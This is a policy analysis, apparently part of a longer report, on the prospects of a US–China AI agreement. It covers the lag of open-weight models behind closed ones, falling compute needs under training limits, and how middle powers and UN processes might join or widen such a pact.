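Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Most newer comparisons are between open-weight models and closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so these comparisons give a rough idea of the national gap. They may overstate it, because Chinese labs keep some models closed too.

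*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a closed model first reached a given score and the day an open-weight model with the same score was released. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
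| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi was 93 days behind by then, because a month had passed since its release.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

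Reports in the fall of 2026 differed on the size of China's AI gap with the US. The state-owned China Daily put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can take months to close. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in December was only 8 percent below the leader's.

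All these figures are for models that people outside the lab can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer.

The number of developers near the frontier is still small. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from another Artificial Analysis index on the day Moonshot announced the model. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Kimi had 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Three American companies and one Chinese company were thus within five points. Amazon and Moonshot, which make the leading open-weight models in the United States and China, are also subject to their governments' authority. The two governments could stop most future releases of powerful weights, but they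 cannot withdraw weights that have already been released.

### What the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and at first offered it only through its own services. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by November 4. Until that day, Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have withdrawn the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights then appeared on Hugging Face, where anyone could download and run them. By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the weights had been public for 15 days, and an agreement between the two leaders could no longer withdraw the model.

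According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data as a precaution, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the hacking ability that anyone can download still rose a great deal. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also try to train the missing skill back in.

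The model's size limits who can run it. According to Maier, Kimi K3, on which the new model is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. That is too much for a laptop, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many chips, and inspectors could not find so small a number.

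A pact signed today would therefore leave every outsider with a model about three months behind the frontier. An outsider that starts by improving Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead of training a model from scratch, may catch up in less than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expected.

### How better methods weaken a limit on computation

A limit on training computation loses force as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score C for each of 179 models, and related it to the number of training operations F:

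C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used one set of training methods across several model sizes, and the estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

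Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how many operations it would take later, and how many H100s could perform them in about four months.

| | Operations needed | H100s for a four-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

The chip counts assume that every chip runs at nearly full speed. Real training runs are less efficient, so the true counts might be two or three times as high. Even so, in three years the site needed for the run shrinks from one that intelligence services can probably find to one that Scher and colleagues think would be hard or very hard to detect.

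If the limit stays at 10²⁶ operations, after three years a lab could legally train a model that would take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train today. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the limit each year to a sixth of its previous level, and each cut would need a new negotiation or a formula agreed in advance. A much lower limit would only postpone the problem. Under the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today after about 2.6 years if research into better methods continued.

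The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The two older Llama families give factors of five and four, and the newest gives twenty. The full range runs from one (no improvement) to fifty. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. If so, a hidden site with a few dozen chips would gain less than the table suggests.

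Anthropic's own figures suggest the problem has already arrived. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Belfield's domestic rules, which begin at about that level, would not have covered them. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported a California safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. If the yearly gain is sixfold, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

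In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation. The writer mentions Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in training methods on the assumption that monitors are watching every cluster large enough to use them. If modest clusters are enough, publication would help people whose clusters nobody monitors. One reply points out that McCandlish was talking about most Claude models, so the strongest may have needed larger clusters.

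### Other things an agreement could limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on what a model has learned, as measured by its pretraining loss. This loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Better training methods would not weaken this limit, because they would also lower the loss.

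Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but thinks a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. For example, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss might have treated the two as the same model.

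The parties could also limit the computing power that labs use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45,

where labor includes the work of AI systems. Tadepalli argues that computing power explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than others had thought, which strengthens the case for restricting it. But the limit would have to be strict. With labor unchanged, halving the computing power slows progress by only 27 percent, and halving the speed of progress takes a cut of nearly 80 percent. As AI agents add more labor, the cut would have to grow.

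### Whether a pause would slow the followers

Followers partly depend on the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train models on the answers of the leaders' stronger ones, which is called distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, followers would soon have nothing newer to copy.

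Suppose the members of a pact are L months ahead and stop completely, and the followers, with no one to copy, move at a fraction f of their former speed. The followers catch up after L/f months. With a seven-month lead, the pause can last 7 months if the followers keep their full speed, 14 if they fall to half and 28 if they fall to a quarter. With a three-month lead, the figures are 3, 6 and 12 months.

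Nobody knows what f is. In Raschka's table, the gap has stayed between about two and six months since 2024, even though the leading labs had more chips and improved quickly. This pattern would appear if followers mostly copied, but also if they were good at finding methods that need less computation, as export controls have forced Chinese labs to be.

The pause would also have to cover research. If leading labs stopped training large models but kept publishing better methods, the training runs followers need would keep shrinking, as in the table. If they stopped both, the yearly gain would probably fall below sixfold for everyone. Followers could still copy a good deal from existing models, and researchers who left a paused lab could take its methods to a country outside the agreement.

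### What excluded states can do

A state outside the agreement can ignore it, keep using open-weight models, and invite developers who dislike the limits to move there. The damage this does depends on the chips it can offer. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the clusters counted. At the speed assumed above, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Rich outsiders therefore already have enough hardware for a run of that size, if they pool it, and mainly lack the leading labs' methods and experience.

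Most countries have no such hardware and could join at little cost, in return for assured access to the members' models.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more bargaining power than other outsiders because the United States and China cannot control the supply of advanced chips without them. If the Dutch government, for example, refused to stop sales to a country that the pact's members wanted to isolate, the restriction would fail. These suppliers could insist on joining the negotiations before they helped. An agreement that limits only American and Chinese labs could work without them, but one that denies chips to outsiders is in practice an agreement among at least six parties.

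Finally, outsiders can build their own systems, which would shorten the agreement's life more than anything else they could do.

### A joint project of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommend that course to "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up with the frontier alone. They argue that if these countries depend on American or Chinese AI, its owners can copy their data, raise the price or cut off the service, but that if they avoid it, they fall behind economically and militarily.

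They do not think that open-weight models solve the problem. Some licenses forbid military uses, and once the models become dangerous enough, security agencies in the leading states will probably press to stop their release. A pact between the United States and China would make that more likely. Outsiders would then lose their cheapest source of advanced AI just as the members agreed to protect everyone.

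The blueprint proposes a partnership with a few central laboratories, based loosely on the physics center CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive proportional rights to the models. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster to rise from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The partnership would look for new methods rather than match American spending.

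Parts of the plan are optimistic. The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for American labs, and it is unclear how many would return. The plan also assumes that members can keep buying American chips, so the US government could slow the project at any time.

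The partnership could both help and hurt a safety agreement. Abecassis and colleagues want it to specialize in reliable AI and to give its members a say in global rules. A public project with many governments watching might also be more careful than a company racing for customers. But it would add a developer near the frontier, and in Gan's model the risk of catastrophe grows when a third lab joins a race between two. The two large powers could reduce the demand for such a project by guaranteeing other countries access to their models. Governments that worry about a sudden cutoff would want more than a promise, such as copies of the models running in data centers in their own countries.

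### States that broker between the two powers

Some middle powers may gain more by acting as brokers between the United States and China than by competing with them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls these middle powers "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

Tran argues that regulators have to trust procedures, such as audits and certificates, more than explanations of how a large model reaches its answers, because even developers cannot fully explain this. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI, so each may accept a certificate from a capable third country that neither controls. Whoever runs these procedures gains influence over the rules.

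According to Tran, these states delay commitments so they can keep both suppliers, side with one power on only some matters, and translate between the two sets of rules. Singapore and Seoul have already hosted international meetings on AI safety.

A broker would be most useful for the checks that American and Chinese officials find hardest to accept from each other. Inspectors from Singapore could visit data centers in both countries and report only whether each had kept its word. But they would still see valuable secrets, and each power would suspect them of passing those secrets on. A broker that profits from dealing with both sides also has a reason to put off its own commitments, and may not want the two powers to get along so well that they no longer need it.

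### Two governments deciding for everyone

On September 28, 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the American–Chinese dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The question raises the main objection to minilateral agreements. Everyone would live with the risks that two governments accepted, and would wait longer for new medicines or cheaper services if those governments chose to slow down. The two might also set limits that suited their own companies and preserved their lead.

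The strength of the objection depends on what the agreement does. If the United States and China restrain only their own labs, they deprive other countries of nothing those countries had a right to demand, and they reduce a danger those countries never consented to. The objection is stronger if they forbid others to train advanced models, deny them chips or threaten their data centers, because they would then be governing countries that have no vote and keeping for themselves a technology they call too dangerous for anyone else. The calculation above suggests that restraint by the leaders alone will stop being enough within a few years, so a lasting agreement would have to move toward restricting other countries, which requires their consent.

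Supporters reply, as they do about climate deals, that a universal process may finish too late. The leaders are only months ahead in AI, whereas worldwide negotiations often take a decade. This is a good reason to start with a small group but a poor reason to keep it small, because the founders could consult others from the first day and give them votes later.

### The record of the universal route

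In September 2024, governments agreed at the United Nations to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarize research but do not recommend policies. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, almost two years after governments agreed to set it up. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with civilian AI.

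The panel could still be useful to a smaller agreement. Finke's proposal depends on someone judging when development can safely continue, and experts appointed by the whole General Assembly would have more standing with outsiders than a committee from two countries. The experts would need to see private models and incident reports, which no lab has offered them.

Asked about the dialogue with Washington, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel but is also willing to continue talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China thus presents the two routes as compatible, but the American government does not, since Trump rejected any worldwide control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly that same month.

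Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, provide the longest record. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to begin developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If Ho and colleagues are right, the computation needed for a given capability will fall about 36-fold in that time.

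The number of countries only partly explains the delay. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Any small agreement on such weapons would have to include both, so a smaller meeting would have faced the same resistance. A minilateral agreement avoids waiting for countries that matter little to the problem, but it does not remove a leading power's opposition to a rule. The long discussion in Geneva at least gave other countries a place to press the reluctant ones, which a private meeting of leaders would not have done.

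### How a small agreement could widen

An AI agreement could widen as the Montreal Protocol did, through trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries, but it would have to grow faster. The table of shrinking training runs gives a rough timetable. At first only a few companies can train a dangerous model. After a year, any country with a large university cluster may be able to, and after three years, almost anyone with a few dozen chips and the right methods. The founders would need the chip suppliers to join almost immediately, and the middle powers with large data centers to join within about a year.

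Countries would join for different reasons. Chip-making countries would want a vote and some payment for the sales they give up. Countries like those in the blueprint would want secure access to advanced models and a say in setting the limits. They would be the hardest to satisfy because they give up the chance to build their own models. Poorer countries would mostly want cheap access to AI and help using it.

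The founders could write much of this into the original agreement. It could let any state join that accepts the same limits and reports on its data centers, promise new members a vote after a fixed period, and set out how the limit on computation will fall each year. Later members would then know what they were joining, and the founders could not demand more of them after gaining the advantage.

Voting would be the most difficult part. Any member could block a change if each new one gained a veto, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If only the founders had vetoes, as under the 1963 test ban, they could block improvements that most members wanted. A compromise would be to require a majority of all members and a majority of those with frontier labs, so that neither group could change the limits without the other.

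Even the widest agreement would not cover model weights that people have already downloaded. Countries can only strengthen their defenses against the use of those weights, for example by fixing software faster or screening orders for dangerous biological materials, and each country can start without waiting for the others.
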